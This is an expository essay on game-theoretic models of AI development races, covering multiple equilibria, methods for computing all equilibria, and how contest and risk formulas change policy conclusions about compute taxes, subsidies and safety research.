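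The history of the race predicted players' choices better. In the main regressions, people were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and those who started with Unsafe tended to choose it again later. People who were behind also chose it more often than those ahead, though this varied with both players' last moves. These patterns fit the idea that early moves steer a pair towards one outcome or the other, but the evidence is moderate. The researchers looked for them after their planned comparisons had failed. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect of the opponent's last move is less than half as large and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

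### Nine equilibria in an industry model

Economists met the same problem in models of how industries evolve, where firms invest, learn and compete over many periods. Applied researchers usually computed one equilibrium by a form of best-response iteration and drew their conclusions from it. In *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and colleagues (2010) studied a model in which two firms gain experience from sales, which lowers their costs, but can also lose it. They traced the model's equilibria as they varied the rates of learning and forgetting, and found up to nine at some rates.

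In some equilibria the two firms end up about equal in size, and in others one dominates, which matters to a competition authority. There are several equilibria because different expectations about the future can each be self-confirming. If the firms' views about the value of their future positions are held fixed, their prices today have only one equilibrium. Besanko and colleagues also show that the standard iterative algorithm cannot reach a substantial share of the equilibria, for the same reason that iteration never settles at 0.5 in the safety game.

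An AI race has both features, since developers learn from experience and act on what they expect their rivals to do. This is a reason to suspect that any detailed model of the race has several equilibria, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

### Four ways to choose

When a game has several equilibria, a researcher who wants a single prediction needs a rule for picking one.

One such rule selects the equilibrium that every player prefers, since the players may be able to find it. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, this rule selects pacing. But some games have no equilibrium that everyone prefers. In the price game of Judd and colleagues, described earlier, each firm wants to be the one that charges the low price. The ranking can also depend on parts of the payoff that don't affect anyone's choice. In the safety game at t = 0, each laboratory gets 4.94 in the high equilibrium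 and 0.007 in the low one. Suppose customers switch to the safer product, so that each laboratory also loses 6 × s when its rival chooses s. A laboratory cannot control its rival's safety, so the best responses and the three equilibria stay the same. But each laboratory now gets −1.02 in the high equilibrium and −0.04 in the low one, so the rule selects the low one.

A different rule, which the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk dominance, selects the strategy that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either one. In the experimental race with p = 0.6 and only the two simple strategies, Safe is the better choice if the chance that the opponent chooses Safe exceeds 68 per cent. Risk dominance therefore selects Unsafe, even though both players would earn more than twice as much if both chose Safe. It selects Unsafe up to p = 0.66 and Safe above that.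 With the payoffs of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* and D nine times W, it selects racing until the risk of catastrophe reaches 18 per cent, while the payoff rule selects pausing as soon as the risk passes 10 per cent.

This rule needs precise payoffs, which nobody has for a catastrophe, and people may not follow it. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the required confidence falls from 68 to 3 per cent, but the participants' behaviour hardly changed. The comparison with two fixed strategies is only rough, because the participants could react to each other during the race.

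A third approach uses history and assumes that players stay near the equilibrium they are already in. This may be reasonable for an established industry, but the researcher must know where the players are now, and AI developers have never been in most of the situations that the models describe. Starting each search from the last answer makes the same assumption, but the order in which a program tries parameter values is not a real history. Responses to history also vary with who is playing. When Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race, models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices reacted differently to an opponent's moves and to being ahead or behind.

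Players might also talk. Roussel and colleagues expect diplomatic trust and signals of intention to decide the outcome in their Trust region. But talk alone may reveal little about what a player will do. In the experimental race with p = 0.6, a player who intends to be Unsafe earns 48.6 if the opponent is Safe and 27.2 if not, so it too would like the opponent to believe a mutual promise to be Safe. The blog post accordingly treats verification and assurance as the hard part of any agreement to pause.

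Fudenberg and Koh quantify how good the verification must be. In one version of their model, a firm's progress becomes visible only after a lag, when it deploys the system. For intermediate risks, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. Joint racing is an equilibrium for every lag, so a short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from the example above, their formulas give 0.61 units of time as the longest lag that allows pacing. Over that time, a racing firm's own progress would multiply its profit by about 3.4. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest lag is 0.09 units.

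Because the rules for selecting an equilibrium give different results, using one adds an assumption to the model that the researcher should state. Reporting each policy's effect at every known equilibrium avoids the choice, but may leave a range of effects too wide to act on.

### Is multiplicity rare in the compute-pricing model?

Jensen and colleagues found that their model rarely has more than one equilibrium unless payoffs jump. How much weight this finding deserves depends on whether their method would have found a second equilibrium if there had been one.

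Their solver returns one answer from one starting guess, and they accept a claim about compute prices if it holds at every combination of parameter values they try. Each check therefore covers only the equilibrium the solver reached, and trying more combinations does not fix this. Repeating the search from many starting points would help, but they do not mention doing so in their description of the method. Even repeated searches would miss any equilibrium that best-response iteration moves away from.

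The base case of the model, where any player can cause a disaster, has a second equilibrium that one can find without a computer. Suppose each player must keep buying some small amount of performance compute, in line with the assumption that nobody can leave the race. If one player buys no safety, its system is certain to cause a disaster whatever the others spend on safety, so their best response is also to buy none. Every player skipping safety is therefore an equilibrium for any θ, α or β, and it involves no jump in payoffs.

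The obvious defence is that no solver would go there from a sensible starting guess. For some parameter values this is right. With θ = 0, α = β = 0.5, A = 16, B = 1, r = 1 and no loss from disaster beyond the prize, even a start with tiny equal purchases of safety and performance leads up to the equilibrium at s = 3 that appeared in the first section. But let α be 0.75, so that safety scales better with compute, and set the minimum performance purchase at 0.0001:

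- If both players start with 0.001 units each of safety and performance compute, the iteration climbs to s = 1.83. Each player avoids causing a disaster with probability 0.65, and the probability that neither causes one is 0.42.
- If both start with 0.0001 units of each, safety goes from 0.016 to 0.0125, 0.0063 and 0.0008, and then to practically nothing. A disaster is certain.

None of these parameter values is extreme. The difference comes from how a player responds to a rival with very little safety. When α is above 0.5, the player's safety shrinks more than in proportion to the rival's, so low safety is self-reinforcing.

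This also affects the conclusions about price. Their first claim, that more expensive compute makes a safe outcome less likely when θ = 0, holds here. In the better equilibrium, the probability of a safe outcome falls from 42 per cent at a price of 1 to 8 per cent at a price of 3. It drops abruptly to zero above about 3.1, where that equilibrium no longer exists and the only symmetric equilibrium left is the one where nobody buys safety. A solver that started too low would return certain disaster at every price, which would wrongly suggest that price has no effect.

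Jensen and colleagues might reply that it is unrealistic to expect every laboratory to ignore safety completely, which is a fair reason to discard that equilibrium. But discarding it is a judgement about selection and does not change how many equilibria the model has. The example also depends on how the model combines risks. Under their alternative rule, where only the winner can cause a disaster, a player's own safety is worth buying even if its rival has none, so this equilibrium disappears. Finding out whether others exist under that rule would take a method that searches for every equilibrium.

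## Methods that search for every equilibrium

The easiest way to look for a second equilibrium is to rerun the same solver from other starting guesses. Stronger methods follow an equilibrium as a parameter changes, or are designed to find every solution of the equations that an equilibrium must satisfy. These methods take more work, and each can still miss equilibria.

### Many random starts

Suppose an equilibrium attracts 1 per cent of starting points. The probability that 100 independent random starts all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and it takes about 300 starts to reduce that to 5 per cent. If 100 starts all end at the same equilibrium, there is unlikely to be another that attracts 3 per cent or more of starting points, because the starts would have missed it at most 5 per cent of the time.

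These percentages depend on how the researcher draws the starting points. With the values used at the end of the previous section, the race model of Jensen and colleagues has one equilibrium with safety s = 1.83 and another in which nobody buys safety. If both players start at the minimum performance purchase and with the same amount of safety compute, the iteration ends with no safety when that amount is below about 0.00012 and climbs to s = 1.83 when it is above.

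| How the starting safety compute is drawn | Share of starts that end with no safety | Chance that 100 starts all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| evenly between 0 and 0.1 | 0.12% | 89% |
| between 0.000001 and 0.1, each tenfold range equally likely | 42% | practically zero |

The dividing point is also an equilibrium. If each player spends 0.00012 on safety, which gives s = 0.0185, the best response is to spend 0.00012. Best-response iteration moves away from this point on both sides, so it will not find the point however many random starts are used. This instability also makes the point an unlikely forecast, but it marks how far safety would have to fall before the race moved to certain disaster.

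Starting the players at different points can also stop the search from converging. In the safety game with the policy lever at zero, suppose one laboratory starts at 0.2 and the other at 0.9. If both move at once, each jumps to the other's position, so they swap places forever. About half of all random pairs of starting points lead to this cycle, which does not occur if the players take turns.

A program can find equilibria that repel the iteration if it solves the first-order conditions directly. *NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2026) describes a free Python package that works this way. The package combines the first-order conditions of all players, extended to cover choices at the edge of their range and limits that the players share, and searches for the choices that minimise the squared error in these equations. Bemporad warns that the package may return a stationary point that is not an equilibrium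 unless the game satisfies certain regularity assumptions, and advises checking the result by computing each player's best response. In the contest with r = 3, for instance, the false equilibrium at 0.75 satisfies the equations exactly.

NashOpt can search for further equilibria in linear-quadratic games, where payoffs are quadratic and the limits on choices are linear. It finds one equilibrium, rules out that equilibrium's combination of binding limits, and solves again. It would therefore miss a second equilibrium with the same combination. Cournot's linear market model is a linear-quadratic game, but the lottery contest and the race model are not.

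### Following an equilibrium as a parameter changes

Path following, which economists also call a homotopy method, starts from one known equilibrium and tracks it as a parameter changes. The program repeatedly uses the slopes of the first-order conditions to predict where the equilibrium will be after a small change in the parameter. It corrects each prediction with a few rounds of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations from a nearby guess. If the path turns back on itself, no equilibrium lies nearby at the next parameter value, so a good program treats the parameter as one more unknown and steps along the curve instead.

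In the race model with the same values, every symmetric equilibrium with some safety spending satisfies

r × (1 + s)³ = 15.12 × s^(2/3)

where r is the price of compute. A program that starts at s = 1.83 and raises the price would trace these points:

| Price of compute | Safety s | Chance that nobody causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.83 | 42% |
| 1.89 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 3.09 | 0.286 | 4.9% |
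| 2.45 | 0.100 | 0.8% |
| 1.00 | 0.0185 | 0.03% |

The price rises to 3.09 and then falls, while safety keeps falling. Every price from 1 up to the bend therefore has two equilibria on this path, and the path ends at the repelling equilibrium that searches from random starts could not find. Besanko and colleagues used this method to find the nine equilibria of their industry model. According to Judd and colleagues, the method can handle models with thousands of equations, including equations that are not polynomials.

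Following the path above doesn't find every equilibrium, because some lie on a separate curve. For example, the equilibrium in which nobody buys safety exists at every price, but the path approaches it only as the price goes to zero.

The safety game has a case that is harder to spot by hand. With the lever t fixed at 0.05, safety at the equilibrium being followed rises smoothly from 0.52 to 0.996 as the steepness of the best-response curve increases from 1 to 10. The path has no bend to suggest other equilibria, but two more exist once the steepness passes about 5.5. At a steepness of 10, they lie at 0.012 and 0.416. Fixing the steepness at 10 and following the lever instead would find all three. So it is worth following more than one parameter, although no number of paths proves that the list is complete.

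### Finding every solution of a polynomial system

A program can find every equilibrium if the first-order conditions are polynomials, meaning sums of whole-number powers of the unknowns. A polynomial of degree 9 in one unknown has exactly nine roots, counting repeated and complex ones, so the program can check whether it has found them all.

Race models rarely come as polynomials, but a change of variable often makes them so. The equation above contains s^(2/3). Writing s = v³ turns it, at a price of 1, into

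(1 + v³)³ − 15.12 × v² = 0

which has degree 9. The same trick works for any fraction. If safety grows as Xs^0.4, the modeller replaces Xs by w⁵, and Xs^0.4 becomes w². Judd and colleagues handle the square root in their price game in much the same way. They give it a name, Z, add an equation that defines Z, and multiply out the denominators.

Exponents should be written as fractions with small denominators. With θ = 0.7, the modeller has to write performance p as y¹⁰, whereas θ = 2/3 needs only y³ and gives equations of much lower degree. Nobody has measured θ precisely enough for this difference to matter, so rounding an exponent is usually worthwhile. Judd and colleagues warn that an exponent such as 5.4321 creates a huge number of solutions to track, and that the method cannot handle irrational exponents.

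To find the roots, the program begins with an equation whose solutions are known. For degree 9 this can be v⁹ = 1, whose nine roots lie evenly spaced on a circle in the complex plane. The program then changes this equation into the target a little at a time and tracks all nine roots as they move:

(1 − τ) × γ × (v⁹ − 1) + τ × target, with τ going from 0 to 1

The method depends on the constant γ being a random complex number. Judd and colleagues show why by gradually changing z² − 1 into 5 − z². Without γ, the z² terms cancel halfway, so the equation has no solution there and both roots go to infinity. With a random γ, the paths avoid such points with probability 1.

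For the race model at a price of 1, two of the nine roots are positive, one is negative and six are complex. Only the positive roots, v = 0.264 and v = 1.223, describe possible choices. They correspond to s = 0.0185 and s = 1.83. Up to the accuracy of the arithmetic, this proves that the model has no other symmetric equilibrium in which players buy safety.

The proof doesn't cover asymmetric equilibria, which need separate equations for each player, or the equilibrium with no safety, where each player's safety spending is at its lower limit of zero. To find every equilibrium, a modeller has to write a separate system of equations for each combination of choices that could be at a limit.

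With several equations, the number of paths is at most the product of their degrees. For the price game that product is 6 × 10 × 10, or 600. Of these paths, 62 end at a solution and the others run off to infinity. Of the 62 solutions, 44 are complex and nine contain a negative number, which leaves the nine candidates described earlier. To test whether a firm could gain from a large price change at a candidate, Judd and colleagues fixed the other firm's price, found every solution of the first firm's first-order condition without using a local search, and compared the profits.

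The first run lost track of 268 paths. Higher-precision arithmetic recovered them all, and none led to a new solution, but a researcher should claim to have found every solution only when no failed paths remain.

### How large a model can be

Judd and colleagues measured the cost on a model in which two firms invest to lower their production costs, which otherwise tend to rise:

| Cost levels per firm | Equations, before and after simplifying | Paths tracked | Time on a 2012 laptop |
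|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 and 8 | 3,328 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 3 | 36 and 21 | 1.6 million | more than a week |

They put the limit at a few dozen equations, depending on the degrees, and judged that a model as large as that of Besanko and colleagues, with up to 1,800 equations, would remain too large to solve for the foreseeable future. Computers are much faster now, and since each path is a separate job, the work is easy to split across many processors. But if every equation has degree 4, a thousandfold increase in speed allows only five more equations.

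Solving the model again for new parameter values takes much less computation. Once Judd and colleagues had the 62 solutions of the price game for one market size, they could follow just those 62 to another size. They again took the parameter through complex values. When they kept it real, some paths broke off at about 1,189 shared customers, where pairs of real solutions merged and became complex. Reusing solutions this way would save a great deal of computation in a study that varies a compute tax over many levels.

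QuantEcon's *GameTheory.jl* (2016), a free package that its developers have kept updating, applies the same idea to games in which each player has a short list of options. Expected payoffs in these games are already polynomials in the players' probabilities, so they need no conversion. The documentation includes a game with three players and two options each that has nine equilibria, four pure and five mixed. The solver finds all isolated equilibria but does not list continuous ranges of them. The documentation gives no limit on game size.

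To use it on a race model, a researcher must replace each continuous choice with a grid, which can create equilibria that the continuous game doesn't have. Suppose the two companies in the lottery contest may spend only multiples of 0.1. If its rival spends 0.2 or 0.3, a company does equally well by spending 0.2 or 0.3, and worse by spending any other amount. The grid game therefore has four pure equilibria, while the continuous game has one, in which both companies spend 0.25. Sagratella (2016) gives a branching method that computes every pure equilibrium when players choose from discrete sets, and it would find all four. Each grid equilibrium is best treated as a starting guess for a search over the continuous range.

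### Games in which effort encourages effort

A full search is much easier in games of strategic complements, where a player gains more from raising its own choice when the others raise theirs. For players who make several choices, the survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) adds the condition that raising one choice must also make raising the player's other choices more worthwhile.

In a supermodular game, best-response iteration cannot cycle if every player starts at their lowest option. Each round of replies never lowers a player's choice, and the process stops at the lowest equilibrium. If every player starts at their highest option, the choices move down to the highest equilibrium. Every other equilibrium lies between these two, so if both runs end at the same point, the game has only one pure equilibrium. Ranzato (2015), in *Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games*,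 works through a game with six options per player, where the run from the bottom ends at options 2 and 3 and the run from the top ends at options 5 and 4.

Echenique (2007), in *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements*, showed how to find the pure equilibria in between as well. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, describes the steps:

1. Find the lowest equilibrium.
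2. Force one player to choose at least one step higher than it does there, and iterate again from that point. The result is a candidate.
3. Do the same for every other player, and then from every new candidate, until there are none left to examine.
4. Discard each candidate at which the player who was forced up would rather go back down.

In the safety game with a grid of 0.01 and the lever at zero, the runs from the two ends stop at 0.01 and 0.99. The algorithm then raises laboratory 1's minimum step by step. The candidates fail the check until that minimum reaches 0.50, where neither laboratory gains by changing its choice. The algorithm therefore finds the equilibrium that ordinary iteration always moves away from. In the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of players, but Dall'Asta notes that it is often far less. Free code in Mv77's software repository, *Equilibria*,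 covers games in which each player chooses a single number.

Most race models do not meet this condition. In the lottery contest, a company at first raises its effort as its rival does, but eventually gives up. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a rival's extra performance lowers a player's chance of winning, which makes the player's own safety less valuable to it. The condition does hold when only the safety choices vary, in the base case where any player can cause a disaster. A modeller studying a rule that fixes every laboratory's performance could therefore use Echenique's algorithm to find every pure equilibrium on the grid.

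### Methods that reliably find one equilibrium

When a game has no pure equilibrium, the modeller must look for a mixed one, which may involve many spending levels. The algorithm in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) starts from a small finite game in which each player has a short list of options. It finds an equilibrium of this game, then uses an "oracle", a routine that finds each player's best response from their full range of options. It adds these responses to the lists and repeats until no player can gain more than a chosen tolerance by switching.

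In the contest with r = 3, each company must spend at least 0.01, because the method needs payoffs without jumps, and both lists start with only that level. The best response to 0.01 is 0.041, which joins both lists and becomes the new equilibrium of the small game. The next rounds add 0.118, 0.252, 0.426 and 0.593, each the best response to the one before. But the best response to 0.593 is 0.01, which leaves the small game with no pure equilibrium, so from then on the companies randomise over the levels on their lists.

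Kroupa and Votroubek prove that, for any tolerance above zero, the method stops after finitely many rounds at an approximate equilibrium. The proof covers any number of players and any continuous payoffs, provided that the oracle finds the best response. A local search may miss it, so the program could stop at the false equilibrium of 0.75. The method returns only one equilibrium, and which one can depend on the first lists and on how the program solves the small games.

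*STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) offers a different guarantee, which is convergence to a first-order Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues designed the STON'R algorithm for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The 2026 paper extends it to any number of players and to payoffs that need not conflict. At a first-order Nash equilibrium, the slope of a player's payoff with respect to each of their choices is zero, or the choice is at the edge of its range and the payoff slopes upwards only towards the outside. Such a point always exists if payoffs are smooth.

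The algorithm starts every choice at its lowest value and works through the choices one at a time. It moves the first until its equilibrium condition holds, then moves the second while adjusting the first to keep its payoff slope at zero, and continues this way through the rest. If a choice reaches the edge of its range, the algorithm either stops holding that choice's slope at zero or steps back to an earlier choice. Under mild conditions on the payoffs, the algorithm cannot cycle, whereas best-response iteration can.

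But a first-order Nash equilibrium may be far from a Nash equilibrium. Kosohorská and colleagues mention a game in which two players each pick a number between 0 and 1. Player 1 earns the squared distance between the numbers, and player 2 loses the same amount. The algorithm starts with both numbers at 0, where neither payoff has any slope, so it stops immediately. Yet player 1 could gain 1, the largest possible payoff, by switching to 1. All nine candidates in the price game would also pass as first-order equilibria, though only two are genuine. STON'R can therefore provide a candidate when other solvers cycle, but it finds only one per run.

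### Which method suits a race between a few developers

If the players in a race model are identical, finding its symmetric equilibria usually means solving one or two equations. All-solution methods solve these easily for any number of players, as long as the exponents are simple fractions.

A model with two unequal players who each choose safety and performance has four equations, which is still manageable, but one with six unequal players has twelve. If each equation had degree 6, the number of paths would rise from 1,296 to about 2.2 billion, not counting the separate systems for choices at the edge.

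The race model of Jensen and colleagues allows a shortcut when players are unequal. In the base case, a player's rivals affect it only through two numbers, the total performance P and the chance σ that nobody causes a disaster. Given trial values for both, each player's first-order conditions involve only its own choices, and solving them gives its share of P and its own chance of causing no disaster. The trial values describe a candidate equilibrium if the shares add up to 1 and the chances multiply to σ. The search therefore has two dimensions, whether the race has two players or six. The same method works under the winner-only rule, with the average of the chances in place of their product.

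Scanning this map does not prove that every equilibrium has been found, because a coarse grid can miss a pair that lie close together. For some trial values, a player's conditions may also have several solutions, and the researcher has to keep all of them. Every candidate also needs the global best-response check. But scanning a few hundred thousand trial points takes little computation, and it can reveal equilibria that repel the iteration or that the iteration reaches from very few starting points.

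For models without this structure, a reasonable routine is to run an equation solver from random starting points spread over several orders of magnitude, then follow each equilibrium it finds as two or three parameters vary. If the contest is decisive enough that a player may do better by quitting, an oracle method is the better choice, because the other methods look for a pure equilibrium, which may not exist.

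## How the choice of formulas changes the answer

Even a search that finds every equilibrium finds only the equilibria of the formulas the modeller chose. The modeller may be unsure of a number, such as the price of compute, or of which formula is right, for example whether a developer's chance of winning depends on the ratio of its effort to its rival's or on the difference between them. Solving the model again with other numbers shows how much the uncertain numbers matter, but it doesn't test the formula, which stays the same in every run.

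Suppose two equal players compete for a prize of 1, effort x costs c·x²/2, and player 1 wins with probability x₁^m / (x₁^m + x₂^m). In equilibrium each player's effort is √m / (2√c). If a researcher unsure about m tries every value from 0.5 to 2, the computed effort at c = 1 ranges from 0.35 to 0.71. But doubling c cuts effort by 29 per cent at every value of m, because √m cancels when one solution is divided by the other. The 29 per cent would look like a very robust finding, although it comes entirely from the form of the two formulas.

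### Ratios and gaps

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of contest functions. The ratio form is the formula just used, which becomes the lottery contest at m = 1. In the difference form, the chance that player 1 wins is

1 / (1 + exp(k × (x₂ − x₁)))

This curve is the logistic function, and k is its sensitivity to the gap. The odds stay the same in the ratio form if both players double their efforts, and in the difference form if both add the same amount. The table gives the chance of winning for the player who makes the greater effort, with m = 1 and k = 1.

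| Efforts | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 67% | 73% |
| 10 and 11 | 52% | 73% |
| 10 and 20 | 67% | 99.995% |

The forms also differ when a player makes no effort. In the ratio form, that player is certain to lose to an opponent who makes any effort, but in the difference form it still has some chance of winning. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit battles on an open field with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form to fit better where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired.

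With a constant cost of 1 per unit of effort, both players always fight in the ratio form, but both may do nothing in the difference form. For example, if k = 0.04 in the difference form and the prize is worth 100 to each player, neither gains by exerting effort when the other exerts none, and each has an expected payoff of 50.

In Hirshleifer's example of the difference form, the prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other. The player with more at stake spends 65.8, the other spends nothing, and the first wins with probability 0.93. In a lottery contest with the same valuations, the players spend 64 and 16, and the first wins with probability 0.8. When the two valuations are close and both large, the difference form with constant marginal cost has no pure equilibrium, though Hirshleifer noted that a rising marginal cost can restore one.

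### A cost increase in two contests

The quadratic cost c·x²/2 has a rising marginal cost, equal to c·x, so it allows a direct comparison. At equal efforts, one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning at the rate 1/(4x) in the lottery contest and k/4 in the difference contest. Setting each rate equal to c·x gives the equilibrium efforts:

- ratio form: x = 1 / (2√c)
- difference form: x = k / (4c)

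Doubling c therefore cuts effort by 29 per cent in the ratio form and by half in the difference form. In the ratio form, the return to an extra unit of effort rises as both players reduce their effort, which offsets part of the higher cost. The difference form has no such offset, because the return is k/4 however much effort the players make.

With k = 2, the two contests have the same equilibrium at c = 1, so a researcher who saw only that situation could not tell them apart. They separate as soon as the cost moves:

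| Cost c | Effort, ratio | Each player's bill, ratio | Effort, difference | Each player's bill, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | no pure equilibrium | |

In the ratio form, a player spends an eighth of the prize whatever the unit cost. A government that used this model to assess a tax on compute would conclude that the tax slows developers down somewhat and leaves their spending unchanged. With the difference form, it would conclude that the same tax slows them more and also reduces their spending.

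The difference contest has a pure equilibrium only when k²/c is below about 15.1. At c = 0.25, k²/c is 16, but the formula k/(4c) still gives an effort of 2 for each player. Each would then win half the time at an effort cost of 0.5, for a payoff of zero. A player who made no effort instead would do better, with a 1.8 per cent chance of winning and no cost. The formula therefore gives a false equilibrium, as in the decisive contests described earlier. The ratio form with m = 1 has an equilibrium at every cost, so a researcher who switched formulas would also have to redo the best-response checks.

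The first claim of Jensen and colleagues, the θ > α/β rule for a common compute price, also depends on the ratio form. A price rise cancels out of their contest function, but it would not cancel out of a difference contest. With choices measured in money, a price of r would multiply the productivity of safety work by r^(θβ − α), as before, but it would also multiply the contest's sensitivity k by r^(−β). At θ = α/β, where price has no effect under the ratio form, a higher price would only make the contest less sensitive. Players would then have less reason to race, so the tax would probably help at some values of θ where the published rule implies that it does harm.

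### Who can cause the disaster

The first two claims of Jensen and colleagues hold under both of their risk formulas, the independent one and the winner-only one, but their third and fourth claims, about whom a government should subsidise, do not hold under both.

The third claim is about two players who differ only in B, the productivity of performance work. In the base case, where every player can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive player is worse for safety than subsidising its competitor when θ is low, and better when θ is high enough. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the same switch happens at θ = −1. Changing this assumption therefore reverses the advice when θ is above −1 but too low for the base case to favour subsidising the more productive player.

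The subsidy directly affects the player who receives it and indirectly affects the rival. Helping the leader widens the gap, and the laggard responds by cutting corners on safety. Suppose a subsidy raises the leader's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the laggard's chance of being safe from 0.7 to 0.5, while the leader's chance of being safe stays at 0.95.

| Risk formula | Chance of no disaster before | After |
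|---|---|---|
| Every player can cause a disaster | 0.665 | 0.475 |
| Only the winner can | 0.900 | 0.905 |

The players behave the same way in both rows. The winner-only formula gives the laggard's recklessness little weight because the laggard rarely wins.

Jensen and colleagues compare subsidies that halve one player's price in a race where one player has twice the B of the other. They find that at high θ it is best to subsidise neither player. So even if subsidising one player is better than subsidising its competitor, it may still be worse than no subsidy.

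Their fourth claim is about players who disagree over A, the productivity of safety work. A player who believes A is low thinks safety is expensive, and Jensen and colleagues call that player safety-conscious. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the difference in beliefs is large enough, subsidising the safety-conscious player is better for safety than subsidising the other, whatever the remaining parameters. This is not true in general under the independent formula. The abstract leaves out the condition that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a policymaker who read only the abstract would not know that the advice depends on it.

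Even under the winner-only formula, the players' beliefs about A have to differ by a large amount for subsidising the better-informed player to be safer. In one example, the true A is 10, and one player knows this while the other believes it is higher. If the second player is only moderately overconfident, subsidising that player can be the safer choice.

"Safety-conscious" could equally well mean that a player expects to lose more in a disaster, so that it has a higher d. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues rerun the comparison with this definition, and the intuition that one should help the careful player often fails:

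| How the players differ | Every player can cause a disaster | Only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One is better at producing performance | help the weaker player at low θ, the stronger at high θ | help the stronger player if θ is above −1 |
| One believes safety is harder to achieve | no general rule | help that player if the beliefs differ enough |
| One expects to lose more in a disaster | help the other player at low θ; at higher θ it depends on A, B, α, β and the price | the same, except that helping the fearful player is also better near θ = 0 if α is low and β high |

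In one of their examples, d is twice as high for one player, and subsidising the player who fears disaster less is safer at every θ they tried. Raising A tenfold and halving B makes it safer to subsidise the more fearful player at high θ.

They explain that the less fearful player gives up safety more readily under competitive pressure. Subsidizing the careful player adds to that pressure, and the careful player may be unable to make up for the safety its rival then gives up. Subsidizing the careless player relieves the pressure, while the careful one keeps most of its precautions. This explanation is plausible, but a government that wants to "support the responsible laboratory" would have to know whether that laboratory is responsible because it finds safety difficult or because it has more to lose, and the model's policy implications may differ between the two.

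### When a safety advance raises the risk

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), by Trager, Bova and colleagues, lets users explore a model of companies that choose how capable a system to build, where more capable systems are riskier. The group Modeling Cooperation built the app with Trager. They start with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and everyone learns it, but a few years later the deployed systems are as risky as before.

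Their answer is risk compensation, meaning that people take more risk when an activity becomes safer, as they may do when they wear a seatbelt. This usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but in a race it can cancel all of it, because a company can use the safety advance to build a more capable system at the old level of risk and so gain on its rivals.

In a footnote, they add that total risk can even be higher than without the advance. They say this requires the improvement to scale to all levels of performance and the model to use a particular functional form to decide who wins. They call both assumptions quite restrictive and the result highly unlikely to apply in practice.

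A small game shows how both assumptions matter. Two laboratories each choose a performance level p. A laboratory's system avoids disaster with probability exp(−(p/a)²), where a stands for the state of safety research. If a doubles, a system with twice the performance is as safe as the old one was. Only the winner can cause a disaster, performance costs nothing, and a laboratory's payoff is its chance of winning times its chance of being safe. At equal efforts, each laboratory stops raising p when the next small gain in its chance of winning is cancelled, in percentage terms, by the loss of safety:

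- ratio form with m = 1: 1/(2p) = 2p/a², so p = a/2
- difference form: k/2 = 2p/a², so p = k·a²/4

With k = 2, both forms give p = 0.5 at a = 1. The table shows the chance of a safe outcome as safety research improves. The last column adds a technical limit of 1 on performance.

| State of safety research a | Ratio form | Difference form | Difference form, performance limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
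| 1 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 57% | 64% |
| 2 | 78% | 37% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 11% | 89% |

Risk compensation exactly cancels the advance in the ratio form and more than cancels it in the difference form. In the difference form, performance grows with the square of a, because the reward for being slightly ahead does not shrink when both laboratories perform better.

The last column shows the pattern that Modeling Cooperation describe. Small safety advances either do harm or have no effect until companies reach the highest performance they can achieve, and after that each further advance reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation draw the odd conclusion that safety research may be most useful when companies don't care about safety, because such companies have already reached their highest performance.

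The other assumption matters just as much. Suppose the advance from a = 1 to a = 2 makes systems safer only if their performance is at most 0.5. In the difference form, both laboratories then stay at 0.5 because they would lose the benefit by going higher, and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 78 to 94 per cent.

How unlikely the perverse case is depends on the model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analyse a race that unfolds over time, in which states learn about a technology and choose when to deploy it and how capable a version to use. There too a safety improvement can raise total risk, because a state may respond by deploying a more dangerous version. Beyond some level of safety, every further improvement lowers the risk, and states that are more hostile to one another reach that point sooner. The reversal thus appears in two models with different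 structures, though under different conditions, and nobody has shown that it has happened in AI.

### Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities

Governments could require AI developers to publish what their systems can do, or encourage them to keep it secret. Two closely related models give different answers about which policy is safer.

The older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), has n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins for certain, and its system is safe with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. When μ is large, capability matters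 much more than cutting corners on safety.

They solve the game for three states of knowledge. With two teams:

- if nobody knows any capability, not even their own, each chooses s = μ/(2e)
- if each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(e + 1)
- if everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead

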